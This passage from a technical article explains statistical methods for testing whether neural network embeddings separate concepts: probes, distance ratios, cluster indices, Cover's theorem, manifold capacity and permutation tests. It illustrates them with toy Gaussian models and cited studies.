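# Statistical Tests of Concept Separation in Model Embedding Spaces

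## Concepts, embeddings and what it means to be separated

Statistical tests of concept separation assess whether a neural network puts inputs that express different concepts in different regions of its internal vector space. A network turns every input, such as a sentence or an image, into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes its output from them. If hateful and harmless tweets get vectors from clearly different regions, that is some evidence that the network represents the distinction. If the two sets of vectors overlap heavily, a content filter built on them will probably perform poorly. A test only assesses whether there is any difference between the two sets. Measuring the size of the difference requires a separate statistic, and finding out whether the network uses it requires experiments that change the vectors and observe the output.

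### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has its own vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the model's blocks have added by that layer. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model therefore produces 640 vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. To get one vector for the whole sentence, called its embedding, a researcher has to pick a layer and a rule for reducing that layer's token vectors to one, which is called pooling.

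Two rules are standard. Write $\mathbf{x}_n^L$ for the vector of token $n$ after the last layer $L$, in a text of $N$ tokens. In the notation of *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), mean pooling and last-token pooling are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{x}_n^L, \qquad \text{last} = \mathbf{x}_N^L .$$

The last token is a natural choice in models that read from left to right, because only its vector can depend on the entire text. However, *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as inputs grow longer, while averaged embeddings degrade less. Max pooling, a less common rule, keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens.

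Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of the concept above a random non-example, so 0.5 is chance. The last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780. This gap is small, but several concepts were so easy that nearly any rule worked, and on the moderately hard ones the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. The better rule also varies across studies and concepts. Sadeghi and Becker found the last token better than max pooling for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used sentences from company reports and news, and got their best results with the last token for environmental content and with max pooling for social and governance content. A finding of separation,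 or of none, therefore applies only to the layer and pooling rule tested, and seeing no separation with one combination does not show that the model lacks the distinction.

### From a concept to two sets of points

A concept is defined by labels on inputs. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, collected 100 sentences for each side of three contrasts: computer science against Shakespeare, information security against the theory of computation, and hateful against non-hateful tweets from the 2020 US election. They averaged the final-layer vectors for each sentence, separately in GPT-OSS-20B (2,880 dimensions) and the older BERT-large (1,024). In each model's embedding space, "hate speech" is then a set of 100 points, and a test can only compare that set with another.

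This makes the choice of examples important. The Shakespeare set contains lines like "Brevity is the soul of wit", and the computer science set consists of textbook definitions. The two sets differ in century, register and sentence form as well as in subject, and any of these differences could separate the clouds. One remedy is to build the second set from the first. For seven of her concepts, including hedging and causation, Agarwal took passages that show the concept and removed or replaced the words that carry it, keeping the two passages in each pair within 25 tokens of each other in length. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted a single word, adding "not" to one copy of a sentence and an article to another, then measured how far each copy's embedding moved. With a Dutch BERT model on short job-skill descriptions, the two distributions of similarity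 overlapped by only 2%. With FastText, an older method, adding the article moved the embedding further than adding "not" did.

### Four claims behind one word

Suppose the embeddings of the two classes come from distributions $P$ and $Q$. "The model separates the concepts" can then mean at least four things:

- $P$ and $Q$ differ in some way, perhaps only in how widely the points scatter.
- The means of $P$ and $Q$ differ.
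- Some boundary divides the classes with few errors.
- Each class forms a compact cluster, with points closer to their own class than to the other.

The silhouette score is a common measure for the last of these. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its class and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other class. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean minimal separation.

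Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In a one-dimensional example, half of class A sits at −3, half at +3, and all of class B at 0. The distributions differ, and the rule "A if further than 1.5 from zero" makes no errors. But both means are 0, so the claim about means is false. Class A is also not a compact cluster. A point at +3 is on average about 3 away from the rest of its class and exactly 3 away from class B, so its silhouette score is about 0.

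Real classes can look like this. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Classes are not Clusters* that one labelled class can split into several clusters and several classes can merge into one. The election tweets could plausibly split this way, with insults aimed at Trump's supporters in one cluster and insults aimed at Biden's in another.

The claim about compact clusters also depends on the units of the space, unlike the claim about errors. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that the lowest achievable error stays the same under any invertible transformation of the data. For example, stretching one coordinate a thousandfold changes nearly every distance but not that error.

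### Probes

Researchers usually look for a dividing boundary by training a probe, a small classifier fitted to embeddings while the model stays frozen. In the simplest case, the probe is a direction $w$ in the vector space. Its score for an embedding $h$ is the dot product $w^\top h$, and scores above some threshold count as "concept present". Researchers fit the probe on some of the labelled examples and measure its accuracy or AUROC on the rest. High accuracy on new examples shows only that the label can be recovered from the embedding.

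Linear probes are closely tied to the claim about means. Most probes minimise a loss called cross-entropy. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from embeddings, proves that if no linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess, then every class has the same mean. The converse also holds, because the loss is convex. A linear probe trained with unlimited data on the points at −3, 0 and +3 would therefore predict 50% for every input. A single cut at 1.5 would classify 75% of the points correctly, but minimising cross-entropy does not produce that cut.

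### Two Gaussian clouds

A toy model makes "how far apart" precise. The two classes are equally common, and each is a spherical Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Their means are $\delta$ apart. The origin is halfway between the means and the first axis runs through both, so the means are at $+\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$ on that axis and at zero on all the others.

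The best possible classifier assigns each point to the class with the higher probability density there. For equal spherical clouds the density depends only on the distance to the mean, so the rule is to choose the nearer mean. The boundary is the flat surface where the first coordinate $x_1$ equals zero. A point from the right-hand class ends up on the wrong side when its noise along the first axis falls below $-\delta/2$, and this happens with probability $\Phi(-\delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The left-hand class is the mirror image. Hence

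$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right).$$

This is 69% at $\delta = \sigma$, 84% at $2\sigma$, and $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%, at $5\sigma$. Theisen and colleagues generalize this to clouds that are stretched in the same way, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The lowest possible error is then $1-\Phi(\tfrac12\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\rVert)$, which reduces to the same formula when $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$.

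The ratio $\delta/\sigma$ is the d′ ("d-prime") of signal detection theory. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) inverts the formula to get d′ from the best accuracy, as $d' = 2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{best accuracy})$. A best accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to means about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

The dimension $d$ drops out only when the two means are already known. A researcher with 100 sentences per class has to estimate the direction between the means from noisy points in thousands of dimensions, and a probe fitted that way can fall well short of 99.4%.

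### The vocabulary of testing

Two finite samples from the same distribution will almost always have different means, so a gap between two clouds is expected even when the distributions are identical. Hypothesis testing is a way to judge whether the gap is more than sampling noise. The analyst begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "no effect". This could be "$P$ equals $Q$" or "the means are equal", and rejecting the first does not establish that the means differ.

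The next step is to choose a test statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. Examples are the distance between the two sample means and a classifier's accuracy on held-out data. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Computing it requires the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis, which can be derived from theory or estimated by shuffling the labels many times. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also depends on every other assumption, including that nobody chose the analysis because its p-value was small.

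The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a cut-off chosen in advance, usually 0.05. In a valid test, the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases with no real difference in which the test still rejects, is no higher than the cut-off. Power is the probability of rejecting when a given real difference exists. Effect size is how large the difference is, measured by $\delta/\sigma$ in the toy model.

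In the one-dimensional toy model with $\delta = 0.5\sigma$ and $\sigma$ known, a two-sided test on the means at the 0.05 level has 94% power with 100 points per class. With 20 points per class, the power is 35%, so the test misses a real difference about two times in three. If the gap is only $0.1\sigma$, the best possible classifier is right just 52% of the time. Yet with 10,000 points per class, the sample means will typically lie about seven standard errors apart, for a p-value near one in a trillion. The evidence for a difference is then overwhelming, even though the difference is almost useless for classifying individual tweets.

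People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and instructors. A common mistake is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Another is to take a large p-value as proof of no difference. Ponde and colleagues, for instance, compared how the hateful and non-hateful tweets scatter in BERT-large and obtained a p-value of 0.130. That result is compatible with no difference, but also with a modest difference that 100 tweets per class are too few to reveal. Their conclusion that the scatter holds no reliable signal seems fair only if "reliable" means detectable in both models at that sample size.

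### Why not just plot the points?

Many researchers start by plotting the embeddings, which means reducing thousands of coordinates to two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the directions in which the classes differ. In the toy model at $\delta = 5\sigma$, suppose the noise has standard deviation $4\sigma$ in three directions perpendicular to the line between the means. The variance along that line is $\sigma^2 + \delta^2/4 = 7.25\sigma^2$, while in each of the three noisier directions it is $16\sigma^2$. A three-dimensional PCA plot will therefore show only noise, with the two classes completely mixed, although a flat boundary in the full space still classifies 99.4% of the points correctly. Ponde and colleagues' PCA plots of the election tweets show this sort of mixing, but the plots alone cannot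 rule out a good boundary in a direction with less variance.

t-SNE and UMAP, two popular non-linear methods, try instead to keep neighbouring points together, and they can err in the opposite direction. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that for any clustered dataset there is another with an arbitrarily small fraction of its silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE pictures. The trick is simple: t-SNE's output does not change when the same constant is added to every squared distance. Keep adding, and all the distances become nearly equal while the picture keeps its tidy islands. They could also go the other way, and wiped out the two visible clusters of a Gaussian mixture by adding one point at its centre.

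Rerunning the method is only a partial safeguard. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters in some datasets change from run to run, while in others the picture is extremely stable but shows noise. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and report that analysts frequently study the relations between clusters in projections that often distort the distances between them.

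A formal test can use all the coordinates, and it requires the analyst to choose one of the four claims. Anyone can check its false-positive rate by running it on data with no difference in them. A test can still mislead if it is repeated many times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "responses" to photographs in a dead fish, ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. The analysis correlated the sentiment labels with many components of many layers, and some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. About one comparison in twenty passes that cut-off by chance. Because the comparisons can be counted, a standard correction for their number should remove these results. A researcher who tries several layers and plot settings and keeps the most striking scatterplot has the same problem, but usually has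 no count to correct for.

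## Distance ratios, cluster indices and linear capacity

A separability measure reduces two clouds of embeddings to a single number. The most direct one compares distances. Let $\bar d_B$ be the average distance between two points from different classes, and $\bar d_W$ the average distance between two points from the same class. The between-to-within distance ratio is

$$R=\frac{\bar d_B}{\bar d_W}.$$

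The distance ratio is near 1 when the classes are identical and large when they form compact clusters far from each other. It requires no training or choice of boundary, but the same value can mean very different things in 2 dimensions and in 2,000.

### A ratio of 1.002 between distinct classes

The two Gaussian clouds of the toy model make this easy to see. Two points from the same class differ only by noise. In each of the $d$ coordinates their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, so their squared distance is about $2d\sigma^2$. For two points from different classes, the gap between the means adds $\delta^2$. In high dimensions nearly all distances lie close to the square roots of these averages, which gives

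$$R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{\delta^2}{2d\sigma^2}}.$$

In 2,880 dimensions, the width of GPT-OSS-20B, with class means $5\sigma$ apart, points from the same class are about $75.9\sigma$ apart and points from different classes about $76.1\sigma$, a ratio of 1.002. The best boundary still classifies 99.4% of the points correctly, because it uses only the coordinate along which the means differ, while every distance also includes 2,879 coordinates of noise. In two dimensions, the same gap between means would give a ratio of 2.9. The ratio near 1 that Ponde and colleagues report for their election tweets could therefore come from classes that overlap heavily or from classes that separate cleanly along one direction.

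An excess of 0.002 can also be strong evidence of a difference. With 100 points per class and no real difference, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.00013 in this model, so 1.002 is about 16 standard errors above 1.

Unequal spread also raises the ratio. If two high-dimensional clouds have the same mean but one has twice the standard deviation of the other, the ratio is about 1.05. Its excess over 1 is 25 times that produced by the $5\sigma$ gap. A researcher who reads the ratio as a distance between class centres would wrongly conclude that the centres are farther apart here than in the $5\sigma$ case.

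### Cluster indices

The silhouette score, introduced earlier for a single point, becomes an index for a whole dataset when averaged over all points. Three other indices use distances differently.

The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between classes by the largest distance within one:

$$\text{Dunn}=\frac{\min_{i\neq j}\ \min_{x\in C_i,\,y\in C_j}\lVert x-y\rVert}{\max_k\ \max_{x,x'\in C_k}\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

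The score is high when a gap separates tight classes. It depends only on the two most extreme pairs, so one mislabelled tweet can make it low even if the rest of the dataset is clean.

The Davies-Bouldin index uses class centres. Let $S_i$ be the average distance from the points of class $i$ to its centre and $M_{ij}$ the distance between two centres. For $k$ classes,

$$\text{DB}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}},$$

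and lower is better. One outlier does little harm here, but the index cannot register a class that surrounds another, because the two centres then coincide.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, proposed the generalized discrimination value (GDV) to compare layers of different widths. They rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation ½, then subtract the average distance between classes from the average distance within them. For $L$ classes in $D$ dimensions,

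$$\text{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\left[\frac1L\sum_{l}\bar d(C_l)-\frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{l<m}\bar d(C_l,C_m)\right],$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance within one class or between two. The value is about 0 for shuffled labels, and the scaling puts well-separated classes near −1.

The values below are approximate and are for the toy model with 100 points per class. For the GDV, the gap is spread evenly over the coordinates.

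| Measure | Better when | 2 dimensions, $\delta=5\sigma$ | 2,880 dimensions, $\delta=5\sigma$ | 2,880 dimensions, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | higher | 2.9 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Silhouette | higher | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Dunn | higher | below 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Davies-Bouldin | lower | 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| GDV | lower | −0.60 | −0.0015 | 0.000 |

The best possible accuracy is 99.4% in both columns with a gap. The Dunn index misleadingly gives pure noise in 2,880 dimensions a much better score than two clearly separate clouds in the plane, because high-dimensional distances are so similar that the smallest is about 90% of the largest. Sampling error in the centres affects the Davies-Bouldin values. Two samples of 100 points from the same cloud have means about $7.6\sigma$ apart, more than the true gap of $5\sigma$, because small errors across 2,880 dimensions add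 up.

Schilling and colleagues describe the GDV as independent of dimension. In one test, they turned each point $(x,y)$ into $(x,y,y)$ and the value did not change. But repeating a coordinate adds no new noise, while the extra coordinates of a wider layer may well add some. In another of their examples, two overlapping clouds in the plane, with means $1.4\sigma$ apart, had a GDV of −0.14, and the best classifier for them is right only 76% of the time. The 2,880-dimensional clouds are far easier to classify, even though their GDV is a hundred times closer to zero.

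Schilling and colleagues also applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets. The average GDV was −0.115 before the transformation, and individual values moved by up to about 0.1 in either direction. They concluded that a random transformation can improve or degrade separability. However, a random square matrix is almost always invertible, and Theisen and colleagues showed that an invertible transformation does not change the lowest achievable error. The transformations changed the shape of the clusters instead. The same caution applies to their most striking finding, which is that in networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the GDV did not improve over roughly the first five layers, and sometimes got worse, before it improved quickly. The classes became no more compact in those early layers, but the labels may have been just as recoverable.

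### Anisotropy and cosine similarity

Many studies of text embeddings replace distance with cosine similarity, $u^\top v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.019. But embeddings from language models are often anisotropic, meaning that they crowd around a few directions, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine.

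One cause is an offset that all embeddings share. In the toy model with $\delta=5\sigma$, the average cosine is 0.002 within a class and −0.002 between classes. We then add the same vector to every point. This vector is perpendicular to the line between the means and three times as long as the typical noise vector, and it raises the averages to 0.9000 and 0.8996. The difference has shrunk tenfold, and both averages are now so high that all the sentences seem to mean nearly the same thing. The boundary moves with the points, so the best accuracy is still 99.4%.

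Subtracting the average embedding removes such an offset, but it does not help with the other common cause, a handful of coordinates with very large variance. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of $100\sigma$, its variance is more than three times that of the other 2,879 coordinates combined, and the cosine mostly depends on whether two embeddings have the same sign in that coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance fixes this but also amplifies coordinates that contain little but noise. In either case, a raw cosine of 0.9 means little without the typical cosine between unrelated sentences in the same model and layer.

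### Evaluating sentence embeddings without a classifier

Keuren and colleagues built their evaluation on cosine similarity because they wanted a result that owes nothing to a trained classifier. As described earlier, they inserted either "not" or an article into copies of a sentence. Each sentence gets up to three copies of each kind, with the new word placed before a randomly chosen word. They compute the cosine between every copy and its original, and smooth the values into two density curves, one for negations and one for articles. These are the Concept Separation Curves. After scaling both curves to sum to 1, they measure

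$$\text{overlap}=\sum_i \min\big(f_i,\,g_i\big),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the heights of the two curves at similarity $i$. An overlap of 0 means the curves are disjoint, and 1 means they coincide.

The Dutch BERT model had the study's best result, an overlap of 0.02 on job-skill descriptions. The same model had an overlap of 0.09 on short Dutch web sentences, 0.29 on Dutch web sentences of all lengths, and 0.94 on English ones. LaBSE, a multilingual model, did best in English, with 0.36 on short web sentences and 0.56 on all lengths. Length matters because one extra word changes a long sentence less. MPNet and RobBERTa had overlaps of at least 0.94 on every corpus. MPNet's curves also had a second peak near −1, as if an added article had reversed the sentence's vector. Keuren and colleagues compare this to a hash function that reacts to word position. This is strange for a model from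 a family trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, and an error in extracting the embeddings seems worth ruling out.

It is less clear how far a low overlap shows that a model represents meaning. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, does not represent meaning, yet its overlap on the job skills was 0.30, against 0.67 for the Dutch version of FastText. This is probably because "niet" ("not") is rarer in these texts than the articles "de" and "het", so adding it moves the vector further. A neutral word as rare as the negation would be a better control. The overlap also ignores which curve lies closer to the original, so a model whose vectors move further for an added article than for a negation could still have a perfect score of 0.

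Anisotropy is less of a problem here because both curves come from the same model, so squeezing all cosines into a narrow band moves the curves together. Dilution is harder to avoid. The authors note that if a model with more than 700 dimensions marked negation in just one of them, the cosine would barely change. Distance ratios have the same problem. Avoiding a classifier means relying on a fixed metric, which gives weight to every coordinate, relevant or not.

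Averages can also hide structure within a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) studied this in vision networks in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. Earlier methods fit one vector per concept to a whole dataset, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues fit one per image. Each vector contains the weights with which a layer's channels best reproduce the concept's outline in that image, such as the outline of a car. Clustering and mixture models can then show how these vectors are distributed. Across six architectures, they found concepts that split into sub-concepts, such as nearby and distant cars, and concepts that overlap, such as buses and trucks.

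The Dunn index is useful for such vectors because it falls under both patterns. If distant cars form a separate cluster, the diameter of the class "car" grows. If the network places a few trucks close to buses, the smallest distance between the two classes approaches zero. A low value therefore indicates that the concepts do not each form one tight, separate cluster, but the clusters must be inspected to find out why.

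### Linear separability and Cover's theorem

Measures based on a direction avoid the dilution that affects distances. Fisher's discriminant ratio takes a direction $w$ and compares the squared gap between the projected class means with the projected variances:

$$J(w)=\frac{\big(w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)\big)^2}{w^\top(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)\,w}.$$

The direction that maximizes $J$ is proportional to $(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. In the toy model, this direction gives $J=\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, which is 12.5 at $\delta=5\sigma$ in any number of dimensions. If two classes have equal means, $J$ is 0 even if their distributions differ in other ways.

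This calculation uses the true means and covariances, which in practice must be estimated from samples. With 100 sentences per class, the variation within the two samples spans at most 198 of the 2,880 dimensions. Along some of the remaining directions, every point in a class has the same coordinate but the two sample means differ, so the denominator is zero and the estimated ratio is infinite. This happens even if the labels are random.

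A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 explains how general this is. It counts the labellings of $p$ points in $n$ dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce. The points have to be in general position, meaning that every subset of up to $n$ of them is linearly independent. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, outline the argument. Write $C(p,n)$ for the count, and add one more point. Some of the existing labellings can be produced by a boundary that passes exactly through the new point. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings turns into two. All other labellings fix the new point's side and remain one. Having to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,n-1)$ labellings of the kind that doubles. Hence

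$$C(p+1,n)=C(p,n)+C(p,n-1),$$

and the solution is

$$C(p,n)=2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

For 200 points in 2,880 dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient from $\binom{199}{0}$ to $\binom{199}{199}$. These add up to $2^{199}$, so the number of separable labellings is $2^{200}$, which is every possible labelling. Even if the labels "hateful" and "harmless" were assigned by coin toss, some boundary would separate them with no errors. Perfect separation of the points used for fitting is therefore no evidence of a concept. It begins to be informative only with far more data. At $p=2n$, here 5,760 points, exactly half of all labellings are separable, and at 10,000 points the share is below one in $10^{400}$.

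A perfect fit is also weak evidence that a probe will classify a new sentence correctly. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) review Cover's result on this in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. If fewer than $2n$ points in a space of high dimension $n$ have a random separable labelling, then error-free boundaries almost certainly exist that put a new point in either class. With $3n$ points, or 8,640 here, the new point can still go in either class half the time. Probes do better in practice because real labels are not random and because fitting procedures tend to produce some boundaries rather than others, so their accuracy has to be measured on held-out examples.

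One objection is that real embeddings do not fill the space. Häberle and Bölcskei point out that data with low-dimensional structure usually violate general position, and they prove that fewer labellings are then separable. If the 200 points lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, fewer than one labelling in a trillion would be separable, and a perfect fit would be impressive. But embeddings may have most of their variance in a few dozen directions and still have small components in all the others. Those small components are normally enough to make 200 vectors linearly independent, and every labelling is then separable, though only by a very thin margin.

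### Does high dimension separate whole classes?

Cover's theorem is about finite sets of points, while stochastic separation theorems describe how separable random points become as the dimension grows. The original one, proved by Gorban and Tyukin in 2017, is that a flat boundary can separate any single point from the rest of a sample with high probability if the dimension is large enough. In the toy noise, which has 2,880 dimensions, the dot product of a noise vector with itself is about $2{,}880\sigma^2$, while its dot product with another is typically within $\pm54\sigma^2$, so each point's own direction sets it apart from all the others. The theorem is useful for patching individual errors of a model, but it doesn't show whether classes can be separated.

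Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, aims to extend the result to two classes. The theorem assumes that

- the coordinates within each class are independent,
- the variances of all coordinates add up to no more than a fixed constant, however many dimensions there are,
- the two classes have different means, and
- the projection direction $w$ is not perpendicular to the difference between them.

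It concludes that when the dimension is large enough, for nearly all such directions, a random point $X$ of one class projects higher than a random point $Y$ of the other with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This probability is the AUROC of the score $w^\top h$.

Zhang's proof starts with the variance of a class along $w$, which is $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. For a random direction, each $w_i^2$ averages $1/n$, so if the total variance is bounded, the variance along $w$ is close to zero when $n$ is large. Zhang then takes half the gap between the projected means as a margin and uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that both classes stay within that distance of their projected means.

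The projected gap also shrinks. Along a random direction it is of order $\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert/\sqrt n$, and the noise falls at the same rate, but the proof treats the gap as fixed while $n$ grows. For example, suppose two classes differ only in their first coordinate, with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, and all other coordinates are constant. All the conditions hold, yet the probability in the theorem is 76% in any number of dimensions. The conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that the projected gap does not vanish as the dimension increases. Zhang acknowledges that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, and suggests starting from that difference and adding a little randomness. But the variance along this direction need not be small.

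The toy model falls outside the theorem anyway. Zhang notes that clouds with equal variance in every coordinate violate the theorem's bound on total variance. Here the total variance is $d\sigma^2$, which grows without limit as $d$ increases. Extra dimensions of this sort leave the best accuracy unchanged and make the boundary harder to estimate. High dimension alone therefore makes separable samples likely but gives little reason to expect separable concepts.

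### Manifold capacity

Any labelling is separable in enough dimensions, so the minimum number of dimensions needed is more informative than separability alone. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) introduced manifold capacity in computational neuroscience, based on this idea. A "manifold" here is the cloud of vectors belonging to one category, and all its points must get the same label. Suppose there are $P$ such clouds in $N$ dimensions, each randomly given one of two labels. The capacity $\alpha=P/N$ is the ratio at which half of these labellings are linearly separable.

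For single points, Cover's theorem gives $\alpha=2$. The simplest extended case is a pair of points that have to share a label. Rotondo and colleagues derive a capacity of approximately

$$\alpha\approx\frac{2}{3-2\Psi},\qquad \Psi=\frac2\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two points. If they coincide, the pair acts as one point and the capacity is 2. If they are perpendicular it is 1, the same as for two unrelated points. At $\rho=0.6$ it is 1.26. So capacity rises as the members of a category move closer together. For a category of $m$ points with no structure at all, Cover's theorem gives $2/m$, which serves as a floor.

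Mamou, Le and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020). They studied BERT, three related models and the first GPT, using categories such as parts of speech, with 50 examples of each. They mainly used a formula from statistical physics that predicts capacity from the clouds' radius, their dimension and the correlation between their centres. Smaller values of all three mean higher capacity. Capacity can also be found by brute force, by varying the number of dimensions until half of the random labellings are separable.

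Linear capacity for words and parts of speech rose from layer to layer when BERT was predicting a hidden word. When the word was visible, capacity started high and fell, because the vectors for the same word in different contexts moved further apart. In networks with random weights, capacity stayed close to its lower bound. Which categories were separable therefore depended on both the layer and what the model had to predict at that position.

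Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed capacity over time instead of over layers. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated nested true/false expressions step by step. Each of the 256 expressions had 31 operations, and the model got every step right in 98% of them. When it had to answer immediately, its final answer was right only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. At each stage of the written solution, Chun and colleagues took the 256 embeddings, grouped them by the correct result of one operation, and computed

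$$\alpha=\frac{2}{N^*},$$

where $N^*$ is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two groups.

They compute $N^*$ without a search. They first reverse the sign of every vector in one group, so that a boundary through the origin separates the groups exactly when all the resulting vectors lie on one side of it. The sums of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone, and $N^*$ is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector after projection onto that cone. If the cone is narrow, few dimensions are enough to separate the groups. For 256 mutually perpendicular vectors, the projection keeps only the positive coordinates, which are half of the total on average, so $N^*$ is 128 and $\alpha$ is about 0.016. This agrees with Cover's theorem, by which 256 points in general position need 128 dimensions for half their labellings to be separable.

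In the middle-to-late layer they examined most closely, capacity for an operation's result peaked just before the model wrote that result. It then dropped almost to the level of random data, and rose again, to a lower peak, when a later operation needed the result. Probe accuracy also peaked at the moment of computation, but it stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. The rise and fall in capacity also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b got every step right in only 66% of cases. It appeared again when Ministral checked loan-style eligibility rules against a written description of an applicant.

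The second peak may appear only because the model is about to write the earlier result again. Chun and colleagues tested this by making the model print asterisks in place of the intermediate logic, and the capacity of the earlier results still rose.

They prefer capacity to probe accuracy because a probe's accuracy depends on regularization, the optimizer and the split between training and test data, while $N^*$ has no settings to tune. Probes can also do well on random features or arbitrary control tasks if the space has enough dimensions. They take high probe accuracy to show that the model has retained a piece of information, and high capacity to show that the information is ready for use.

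The first reason is valid but incomplete, because capacity also has a built-in choice. Random dimensions mix all directions in proportion to their variance. If a layer shrinks only the direction that encodes a result, capacity falls towards the random level, but a probe with enough data can still read the result, and so could a later layer with suitable weights. The measurements therefore show that results become prominent when they are needed and fade afterwards. It is plausible that prominent results are "ready for use", especially given the timing and the asterisk experiment, but none of these experiments altered the embeddings to see whether the answers changed. Chun and colleagues also caution that their method assumes the model reads its intermediate results linearly, and that they have tried it only on small and medium-sized models and on tasks with a fixed tree of steps.

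## Permutation tests and what their p-values mean

In the toy model, a distance ratio of 1.002 was about 16 standard errors above 1. That calculation assumed Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, but the noise distribution of real embeddings is unknown. A permutation test instead builds the null distribution from the data. If the labels "hateful" and "harmless" are unrelated to the embeddings, shuffling them at random should give statistics similar to the observed one.

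### The algorithm

1. Choose a test statistic $T$, such as the distance ratio.
2. Compute it with the real labels to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the labels among the embeddings, keeping the class sizes fixed, and compute $T$ again. Do this $B$ times.
4. Count the shuffles $b$ in which $T$ is at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and report

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If 11 of 999 shuffles give a ratio at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the embeddings, so the distances between them need computing only once. With 100 sentences per class, there are about $9\times10^{58}$ ways to assign the labels, so researchers use a random sample of them.

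The added 1 stands for the real labelling. Under the null hypothesis nothing distinguishes it from the shuffled ones, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, work out what happens when software reports $b/B$ instead. With a cut-off of $\alpha$, the false-positive rate becomes

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha\rfloor+1}{B+1}.$$

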